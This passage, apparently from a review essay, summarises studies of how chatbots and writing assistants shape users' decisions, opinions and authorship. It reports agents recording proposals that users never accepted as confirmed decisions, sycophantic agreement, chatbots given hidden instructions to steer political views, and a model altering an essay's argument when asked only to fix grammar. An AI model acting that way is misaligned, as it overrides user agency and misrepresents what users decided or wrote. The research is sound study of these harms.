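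Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and gave an agent credit only if it responded correctly in both versions, so an agent that always acted or always asked would score zero. They tested four models with several memory systems, and the best combinations got 23 per cent of the pairs right. With the full conversation history, the models scored from 3 to 14 per cent.

They also examined what two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored in memory. Of the model's proposals that users had never acknowledged but the agents had kept, between 86 and 100 per cent were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. This directly threatens user agency, because the agent may act on a decision the user never made, and the user may not know that the note exists.

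The histories were artificial, and silence from real users is harder to interpret. In a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users ignored 24 per cent of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41 per cent only implicitly. A person who replies to "Shall I keep these short from now on?" with their next question may well have agreed. But when the proposed action has real consequences, asking for explicit agreement takes little effort.

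Chen and colleagues reduced this failure by adding a written ledger that recorded who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied. They also added a check before any consequential action. With the full conversation history available both before and after these additions, one model's score rose from 6 to 56 per cent and another's from 13 to 49.

### Feeling understood after clarifying questions

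An obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask more questions before it answers, as some products now do. In *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues tested how answering such questions affects people. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a dinner, with a list of firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, which the chatbot's answers then followed. The chatbot answered the other half straight away.

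Zheng and colleagues prepared all the answers in advance. Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke one of the listed requirements. In the smart lock task, for example, the buyer needed the lock installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to install it themselves, the faulty answer recommended a lock they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

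People who had answered the questions rated the chatbot's understanding of what mattered to them at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, while the other group spent 81 seconds, and they accepted 52 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group.

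Feeling understood went with answers that better suited people's tastes, but not with more correct ones, since both groups received the same number of errors. People who had answered questions also requested fewer changes based on preference. The experiment shows what happens to people's scrutiny when mistakes remain. Because Zheng and colleagues planted the errors, it can't show whether questions help a real chatbot make fewer mistakes, though they may well do so.

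People also accepted more of the correct answers after the questions, 76 per cent compared with 61. The gap between acceptance of correct and faulty answers was about the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 percentage points. The questions seem to have made people more likely to accept answers in general, without noticeably changing how well they told correct answers from faulty ones.

The effect was strongest for the parts of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. People accepted 60 per cent of the answers with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43 per cent of those with an error elsewhere. Grounding theory may explain this, because between people, a question followed by a fitting reply is good evidence that a matter is settled and needn't be revisited. Here the chatbot had settled what the buyer preferred, and the buyer may have assumed that it had dealt with the delivery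 date too. But the answers also matched people's choices on those parts, which may have been enough to stop them looking closely. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Mutual shaping or shared meaning

One could reasonably argue that user and model share meaning whenever their exchange works, at least in tasks where both can see the result, because a misunderstanding would soon show up. People don't check much in casual conversation either, and according to grounding theory they need only understand each other well enough for their purpose. When someone typed "put ID0 on 0,0" and the right piece appeared in the right place, "ID0" worked as a shared reference for that pair, as "the café" does for two friends.

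In many of the other cases, a misunderstanding would have gone unnoticed. Acceptance is evidence of understanding only if it would probably have been absent without that understanding. GPT-5.2 repeated descriptions in full and then placed the wrong basket. Hermes and OpenJarvis recorded agreement where the user had said nothing. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whichever side is telling the story, so its agreement gives the user little evidence about the quarrel. In a milder case, users in Zheng and colleagues' experiment took two good questions as a sign that the rest of the answer was sound.

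Most of these exchanges are therefore better described as mutual shaping than as shared meaning. They support the weak claim that each side influences the other, but the evidence that users influence the model is much firmer than the evidence that the model influences users, which comes from studies without comparison groups. The exchanges give little support to the strong claim that the two sides share meaning. Different design choices could change that, since a ledger, a view of the same board and more reasoning time all made a difference.

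The user with the friend's message can test whether the chatbot's answer fits what they meant by asking it to draft a reply to the friend. The draft will probably be based on one reading of the quarrel, which the user can compare with their own. They would learn very little by asking "Do you see what I mean?", because the chatbot will almost certainly say yes.

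## How a model's suggestions change what people write and think

Unlike most of the conversation studies, experiments on writing have comparison groups. Some people write with inline suggestions (model-written text that appears at the cursor), and others write alone. These experiments can therefore help test Barandiaran and Almendros's idea of midtended agency, in which a writer takes a machine's suggestion as their own.

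### From "What do I think?" to "Do I agree?"

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write a short opinion piece on what social media does to society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an assistant running on a GPT-3 model suggested a continuation. The assistant favoured social media for some writers and criticised it for others, and they learned about this slant only at the end. Right after writing, each person watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking as each suggestion appeared.

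In standard theories of writing, a writer thinks about the topic, recalls something relevant and then looks for words. The 19 participants in a study by Bhat and colleagues began this way too. One remembered how his wife had lost friends over political arguments online. When the model's suggestions appeared, his attention moved to them. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," he said. "I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues call this step attention capture.

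In the second step, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, usually by asking "Do I agree with this?" Several participants pointed out that this takes less effort than asking "What do I think?" Suggestions also pass this test easily. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because, he said, "they weren't wrong". Another participant thought the sentences sounded like they came from someone who had researched the subject. She and one other began pressing Tab to accept suggestions before reading them to the end.

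In the third step, the writer makes the accepted idea personal. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, found it generic, and then explained from his own experience why he believed it. Others shortened sentences or swapped in words they use more often. These edits mostly kept the idea the same. One writer described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

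Bhat and colleagues call the whole process reactive writing. It can continue even when a writer rejects a suggestion. One participant disliked her assistant's cheerful view of social media and felt like arguing against it, so the assistant still influenced what she wrote about. Three of the 19 participants found the suggestions mostly annoying, and the man whose wife had lost friends typed fast so that none would appear.

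A replay helps people remember, but they may still give reasons they didn't have at the time. Nineteen interviews also can't show how common reactive writing is.

### What the session logs add

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in keystroke records from an earlier experiment led by their co-author Maurice Jakesch. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

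The two papers draw on the same sessions, so they are not independent evidence that suggestions change what people write. *Reactive Writers* adds the interviews and a closer look at how the texts were written. The sessions used GPT-3, which is several generations old. Some interviewees accepted suggestions because they admired the prose, so a more fluent model might have more influence, but the logs can't show that.

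After removing incomplete records and outliers, Bhat and colleagues had 1,291 sessions: 462 in which people wrote alone, 423 with the positive assistant, and 406 with the critical one. On average, people with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but saved little time, spending 248 to 250 seconds on their essays compared with 269 seconds for people who wrote alone.

Reading the suggestions probably used up much of the time that accepting them saved. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. If the people writing alone had been shown suggestions whenever they paused, the suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues conclude that writers spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating what the assistant offered. The overall saving was small, at 20 seconds, and its exact statistical significance is doubtful because the reported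 test implies about 1,515 sessions instead of 1,291.

Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in the essays people wrote with it. Across all topics and both assistants, when a topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points higher, its share of the final text was about 6.4 points higher. Its share of the text people had typed themselves was about 2.4 points higher.

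The results for individual writers were similar. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the essay, and with about 2 more words on it that the writer had typed. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay mentioned it were almost four times as high, and the odds that the writer typed something about it were 1.65 times as high.

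The assistant can't be responsible for all of this, because its suggestions continue what the writer has already typed. Someone who types "Teenagers can be cruel to each other online" and pauses will probably get a suggestion about bullying, so the essay and the suggestion share a topic that the writer chose. If the writer accepts the suggestion, the next one builds on it, so influence soon runs in both directions. The correlations don't show how much runs each way.

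Participants were assigned at random, so those who got the critical assistant should have been about as interested in addiction and bullying beforehand as everyone else. They nevertheless wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while those with the positive assistant wrote more about staying in touch with friends and with people around the world. The assistants caused these differences, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from accepted text and how much from the three steps the interviewees described. Bhat and colleagues themselves call their work "not strictly causal".

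### Feeling in control of the text

The interviewees felt firmly in control throughout. They said they weren't worried about the assistant's influence because they could reject any suggestion, or edit or delete it later. One said he didn't think it had influenced him, because he had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. But he had used others, and the ones he turned down could still have directed his attention.

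Another participant noticed the change and didn't mind. "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance," she said, adding that she could have taken back anything she disagreed with. She could have, but she couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues compare this with an old finding that newspapers influence which topics people think about more than their opinions on them.

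The gap between the sense of control and actual influence is more specific here than in Yun and colleagues' study, where users didn't know that their chatbot had goals. These writers could see every suggestion in full and had the final say on each. They were right to feel in control of each sentence, but that feeling was a poor guide to their control over the essay as a whole. A person can approve ten true sentences about the harms of social media, one at a time, and end up with an essay that doesn't reflect how they would have weighed the harms against the benefits.

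### Whether opinions change along with the text

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can let an assistant steer an essay and still keep their own opinion. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out only the favorable results.

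*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also covered unrelated issues, to disguise its purpose.

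On a five-point scale, the people who had written with suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who had written alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, which contained the model's arguments too. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the readers also saw the arguments only once, before they started, whereas the writers met them one at a time when they were looking for something to say.

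About 30 per cent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its text, but their opinions also shifted towards its view. Comparing them with people who wrote alone is less reliable than comparing the full groups, because they chose whether to accept the text. People who reject every suggestion may be those who disagree with the assistant, which would make a shift towards it harder to find. The result also fits the interviews, in which writers took up ideas from suggestions they had rejected.

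The first experiment had no record of what people thought beforehand, so for the second, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions favoured the liberal or the conservative side, depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions towards the side its suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not.

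Around three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

These experiments used new participants, newer models and different topics, so their evidence is separate from Jakesch's. But Jakesch, Bhat and the information scientist Mor Naaman worked on both *Reactive Writers* and these experiments, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. The meaning of the survey answers also needs more study, because someone who has just argued for standardised testing may report a favourable opinion partly to be consistent, without having changed their mind in any deeper way.

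### Why warnings didn't help

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it right after, but neither reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar measures have had some success against misinformation, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised".

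The wording of the warning may be part of the explanation, but press accounts of it differ. Dolan says that the researchers explicitly told people about the bias. Science News compares the message to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes a warning about possible misinformation. A general notice would give a writer little to act on, especially when the suggestions contain no obvious errors.

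Williams-Ceci also lists three possible explanations for the shift in opinion, which the experiments could not distinguish. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from the essay, much as they might infer from an empty plate that they were hungry. Or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily than opposing ones.

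If any of these explanations is right, it would make sense for a warning to fail. A warning gives the writer a reason to distrust the assistant, but a writer who asks "Do I agree with this?" isn't relying on the assistant's word, and may add a reason of their own that the warning doesn't address. Someone who learns about the bias afterwards still has an essay that they worked on and mostly agree with. The warning also doesn't supply the arguments that the assistant left out.

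Corrections that address the content seem to do better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could raise or lower belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. Conspiracy theories make factual claims that a correction can show to be false, whereas an essay on the death penalty may contain no false claims.

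Distrust of a model can also make people harder to persuade in conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions. People who had reason to think that it favoured the party they opposed changed their minds less. They could treat ChatGPT as an opponent, but an inline suggestion continues the writer's own sentence in the writer's own voice, so a person may not experience it as coming from one side of a debate. Williams-Ceci's team suspects that, to work, a warning would have to appear next to the biased suggestion as the person writes, but hasn't yet tested this.

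### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested outside the laboratory whether a company could change its users' politics by quietly giving a chatbot an opinion, as the results so far might suggest. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

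Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, as the issue because few people hold firm views on it and it connects easily with everyday questions about money and work. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to bring up the policy whenever it fit naturally into a conversation, and to add one or two sentences against the user's position. The other 1,738 used an ordinary version. Velez and colleagues assigned 632 of this second group to one final conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, and just over 500 of them took part.

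Velez and colleagues measured opinions with three questions and reported the change in standard deviations, which compare the size of a shift with how much people ordinarily differ. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

Velez and colleagues also converted these figures into votes by counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" in an imaginary referendum. The covert version changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert version may not have changed any votes. They decided on this calculation after seeing the data, but they had planned to measure the difference in standard deviations, so the overall contrast between the covert and open versions is secure.

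People who used the covert version were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, so it wasn't entirely covert. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend. These differences were between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

### Why the two kinds of experiment differ

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that a writing assistant shifted people's views by almost half a point on a five-point scale. In the same units, Velez and colleagues found a shift of 0.49 points after an open conversation and 0.05 after eight weeks of covert remarks. The issues and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the writing assistant seems to have had about as much influence as an open argument and around ten times as much as the covert remarks.

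Whether the influence was hidden can't explain why the remarks had so little effect and the writing assistant had so much. Most people didn't notice the writing assistant's bias, so hidden influence can work. The open conversation also worked, even though people clearly saw that it was an attempt to persuade them. This fits the failure of the warnings, because knowing that someone is arguing for a position doesn't make the arguments weaker.

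A simpler explanation is that many people never received the message. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the relevant group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it, although everyone was paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. Even after Velez and colleagues added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. In the writing experiments, by contrast, everyone had to write about the issue, and an argument could appear whenever they paused.

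The estimates from Velez and colleagues show how far exposure goes towards explaining the gap.

| What people experienced | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert version, everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for people the arguments reached | 0.068 |
| The same, for people with an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours | 0.099 |
| Hidden instructions during a conversation people had payment to hold on the topic | 0.17 |
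| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Missing the message accounts for a factor of about two. Recency may account for some of the rest, because people answered the questions minutes after the open conversation, whereas a hidden remark could have been weeks old. The 24-hour figure is only weak evidence for this, because what people chose to talk about affected whether they were in that group, and Velez and colleagues say the estimate is not causal.

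The fourth row comes from a pilot study in July 2026, before the main experiment. Participants earned money for discussing social media with the chatbot. For some, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for others it had instructions to give a balanced account. The shift was about five times as large as in the main experiment, although the instructions were just as hidden. The topics differed, but this result is good reason to think that hidden persuasion can work when the conversation is on the right subject.

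The amount of argument also matters. In a typical conversation with a hidden remark, the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, largely because they supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. A passing remark contains so little information that it lacks most of the AI's advantage.

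However, people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such remarks received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further. Both averages are too low for us to infer much about the effect of twenty such conversations.

Suggestions may influence people more when they are writing than when they are reading. Someone who reads a remark about basic income in an answer about their savings can ignore it, but someone in the middle of a sentence has to decide what to do with the suggested ending. The weaker effect of the fixed list in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment also suggests this, but nobody has yet compared an inline suggestion with a hidden remark of the same length on the same issue.

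### What the findings imply for everyday use

The main obstacle in the eight-week experiment was that a chatbot with a hidden agenda had to wait for the user to raise the right subject. A writing assistant doesn't face this obstacle because the user has already chosen the subject. When someone drafts a letter to a newspaper about the death penalty, for example, the assistant suggests text on that subject at every pause. The small effect that Velez and colleagues found is therefore reassuring about chatbots with hidden agendas in ordinary conversations, but less reassuring about suggestions in a document.

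The experiments required people to write about a political issue, and it is unclear how often people do this with an assistant in ordinary use. Only about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the service that Velez and colleagues ran concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power of AI in studies hasn't shown up in the real world. The experimenters also biased the writing assistants on purpose. Bhat and colleagues think that ordinary assistants may interrupt writers in much the same way, but they limit their strongest conclusions to assistants that push an opinion.

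A change of opinion is also not always a loss of user agency. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. The writing assistants seem to have offered reasons. One interviewee said she wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech by herself, and she may well have been glad of the reminder. The failure of the debriefing could even mean that people stood by their new opinions after learning where those opinions came from.

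If two similar people write about the same question, and chance gives one an assistant that favours testing and the other an assistant that opposes it, they will tend to finish with different opinions. Neither has considered the evidence the other saw. Knowing this would give them a reason to think again, but most people in the experiments didn't know it. Participants could inspect the reasons the assistant suggested but not how those reasons were selected, so it is doubtful that they would endorse their new opinions on reflection, though nobody has shown them both sets of suggestions and asked.

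### How long the shifts last

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only in the short term, so it is unknown how long the effect of a writing assistant lasts. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so they did not measure how long the effect of their open conversation lasted either.

The pilot study on social media gives the best clue to how long these shifts last. The shift of 0.17 standard deviations had fallen to 0.10 after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks, and was 0.03 after nine weeks, too small to tell apart from zero. But until the eighth week, people who had talked to the one-sided chatbot remained less likely, by about 0.1 standard deviations, to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Velez and colleagues hadn't preregistered the pilot, and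 they compared the one-sided chatbot with a balanced one rather than with no conversation.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports in its abstract that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those beliefs had no detectable effect.

A fading influence could still matter if a person uses the same assistant every day, because each use might renew it. Weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign of the influence building up, but most participants had seen very few of the arguments. A text can also still express an assistant's view after its writer has stopped holding it, as when a writer accepts an assistant's view of a colleague in a reference letter and later returns to their earlier opinion.

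Some remedies follow from how reactive writing works, although the experiments didn't test them. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers keep inline suggestions for moments when the writer's direction is already clear, and put new ideas in a sidebar, preferably several at a time. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his. He can also compare the finished text with his notes, a check that the people in the experiments didn't have.

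## Whether AI-assisted text still speaks for its author

Someone who, unlike Naaman, sends a model's draft after changing a few words might still say, "I read it and I stand by it." That approval is enough under the endorsement test of authorship, whereas the origination test requires the writer to have supplied the ideas. A text can pass one test and fail the other, and even a text its writer has approved may give readers a false picture of the writer.

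### What readers inferred from approved paragraphs

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,501 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and race. Each writer got three political propositions from a pool of 100, which included making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible in the UK. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The software then passed the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which generated a new paragraph for the writer.

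The writers then had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, and their edits were mostly light. They preferred the model's version in 63 per cent of cases and their own in about 16 per cent. They weren't saving themselves any work, because they had already written a paragraph. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the model's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

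Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 measures without knowing that AI might be involved. The main comparison left out cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, so it covers text that people might have sent. Readers' impressions differed on all 29 measures. The table shows some of the differences, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| What readers judged | Change with AI assistance |
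|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 points |
| How clear it was | +9.5 points |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 points |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 points |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 points |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 points |
| Odds of seeming more educated | 5.3 times as high |
| Odds of seeming to have a higher income | 4.4 times as high |
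| Odds of seeming to be a native English speaker | 4.1 times as high |

Odds rise faster than percentages. If readers had a 50 per cent chance of taking someone for a native speaker, making the odds 4.1 times as high would raise that chance to about 80 per cent.

These figures compare two impressions of the same person but don't show which was right. Some people write less confidently than they feel, and a model might make up for that. But a model's rewrite doesn't change the writer's schooling or income. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

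Across the 20 measures with a 0–100 scale, readers' impressions of the writer shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model got only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it got the bullet points. When it got the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. Giving the model the writer's reasons therefore reduced the shift only slightly compared with giving it a single number, while giving it the writer's own sentences reduced it more.

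### Why writers let the changes stand

The writers didn't want all of these changes. When Röttger and colleagues asked them how acceptable various effects would be, they rated seeming clearer at 81 out of 100 on average and seeming more politically extreme at 35. Yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, even though they had just set out their own views in writing, much as Naaman does.

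The earlier writers may not have known that AI could have this effect, so the researchers recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the notice before editing and again before choosing a version. They edited no more than the others and preferred the model's text about as often. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems right about ignorance of the general risk, but a writer who knows the risk may still be unable to see the effect in a particular paragraph, because they can't read their own opinion as a stranger would.

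The effects that writers liked tended to come with the ones they disliked. In a further experiment, the model generated several paragraphs and another program picked the one that should seem closest to the writer's own position. This cut the shift towards extremeness from 7.4 points to 3.4, whereas telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help. But the selected paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident than the usual AI versions, and writers preferred the model's text in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59. A company that made its assistant more faithful in this way could therefore make it less popular.

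Other people may act on the false impression. In one experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the author of a paragraph, and they entrusted about 1.6p more on average when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.5p where the model had most changed how the writer came across and 0.6p where it had changed this least. This doesn't show that the distortion itself produced the trust, because models changed weak paragraphs most, and readers may trust someone more when a badly written paragraph becomes a good one.

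The stakes were also low, since none of the writers had to defend their paragraph to anyone they knew. People may well check a letter to their employer more carefully.

### When an edit changes the claim

A model can change a writer's argument even when it is asked only to correct the text. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for such cars. Told to fix only the grammar, a Claude model wrote that the "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reason favoured the cars, but the edited essay still concluded that America was not ready for them.

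The students never saw these versions, so nobody knows how many would have caught the error. The error is easy to miss because the new sentence is fluent and keeps most of the original words.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use a chatbot however they liked, and about half of them had it generate much of the text. The proportion of neutral essays was about 69 per cent higher among these heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that AI makes people sound more extreme. Röttger's writers had told the model which side they were on, whereas someone who asks for an essay on an open question may well get a balanced one. The heavy users also chose to rely on the chatbot, and perhaps had weaker opinions to begin with.

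Compared with the control group, they said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. So a writer can be content with a text that they don't think sounds like them.

### Feeling that a text is one's own

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports an early study of this feeling, from July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of a GPT-3 text for another, chose a third from three generated texts, and simply received the fourth. They then uploaded each postcard to a website with a space for the author's name.

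In a study by Draxler and colleagues, participants mostly felt that the generated postcards belonged to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author in each of the three AI conditions. The researchers called this gap the AI ghostwriter effect and found it again with 96 other people. Some participants regarded the AI as just a tool. One worried that people would be offended to learn that the participant hadn't bothered to write the text.

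Later studies suggest that the feeling of ownership is easy to change. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, gave 176 people an editor that suggested one sentence at a time on request. When people wrote with AI, they rated their ownership of the text 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale than when they wrote alone. The tasks may explain some of this, because people wrote an email alone but a proposal and a cover letter with AI. Within the AI tasks, ownership was 0.43 points higher among people whose assistant imitated a sample of their earlier writing, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the assistant.

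Editing can have a similar effect. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded right. The participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as texts they had written alone did. By a computer measure of style, editing moved the drafts towards each person's own writing but left them closer to the model's. That measure relied on only a few samples of each person's writing, all from other tasks, and may count features that the writers don't care about. The writers could therefore be right that the edited texts sounded like them in the ways that mattered.

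People who write with AI can later misremember where their ideas came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people propose solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half the ideas and half the sentences. A week later, people saw the sentences again and said whether each idea had come from them alone or with AI support. When both the idea and the sentence were their own, they identified the source of the idea correctly 92 per cent of the time. When the idea had come from the chatbot but they had written the sentence, they were right only 38 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They usually remembered these ideas as their own. Putting an idea into their own words seems to have made it feel like theirs.

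### Whether assisted texts grow more alike

If many people use the same few models, their texts may become more alike. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers' ratings on most measures varied less across AI-assisted paragraphs than across paragraphs people wrote themselves. For example, writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained about 3. Baumler and colleagues found that a person's edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to that person's unaided writing.

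Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tried to separate ideas from wording. They asked 644 native and non-native English writers for metaphors about experiences such as sitting through a very boring class. One group worked alone, and another first saw five metaphors from a model. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then got suggestions for the sentence explaining each one. Dong and Yakura used a program to score each metaphor's similarity to the average of the others.

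| Group | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Saw the model's metaphors first | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Got help only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura conclude that ideas stay varied when people supply them and AI only polishes the expression. Their design almost guarantees this, because people in the third group composed each metaphor before the model suggested anything for it. The more informative result is that this group's texts also became more alike when the analysis included the explanations as well as the metaphors, so having the idea first does not protect the way a writer expresses it.

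Assistance can also weaken signs of where a writer comes from. In an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants, inline suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024). *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts showed weaker traces of their writers' native languages after a model rewrote them. It treats that result as an upper limit, because researchers don't usually have a model rewrite a whole abstract.

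None of this makes a particular text insincere, because two people can honestly hold the same view and express it in the same words. But a reader who gets two similar letters learns less about how their senders differ.

### Chat windows and shared editors

The design of the software may affect how much of a text the writer contributes. With a chatbot, the user usually asks the model for text. A shared editor lets both user and model change the same document, with a chat window beside it for discussion.

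In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) compared writing with an AI through chat alone and through chat with a shared editor. At a museum in Sydney in 2023, 12 visitors wrote a short science fiction story with chat alone and 11 wrote one with both. Afterwards they answered 13 questions on a five-point scale, including whether the AI had done most of the work, whether the story contained words they had written, and how immersed and directly involved they had been. They also described their own role and the AI's.

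The differences were largest on these four questions and all favoured the editor, but with so few people none was statistically significant. The descriptions fit the same pattern. People with chat alone mostly said they had provided ideas and instructions, and one compared it to handing over a cake recipe. People with the editor more often said they had written something themselves and asked the AI to improve or expand it. These measures record how involved people felt. Ocampo and colleagues don't report how much of each story the visitors wrote, which would be a more direct test.

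One visitor who used the editor said, "the style of the writing no longer feels like mine." In a second study, which had no comparison group, 25 people tried an improved version. Most enjoyed it, but several couldn't tell which changes the AI had made. Marking the AI's changes would help writers check them, and might prevent some of the memory errors that Zindulka and colleagues found.

### When endorsement and origination disagree

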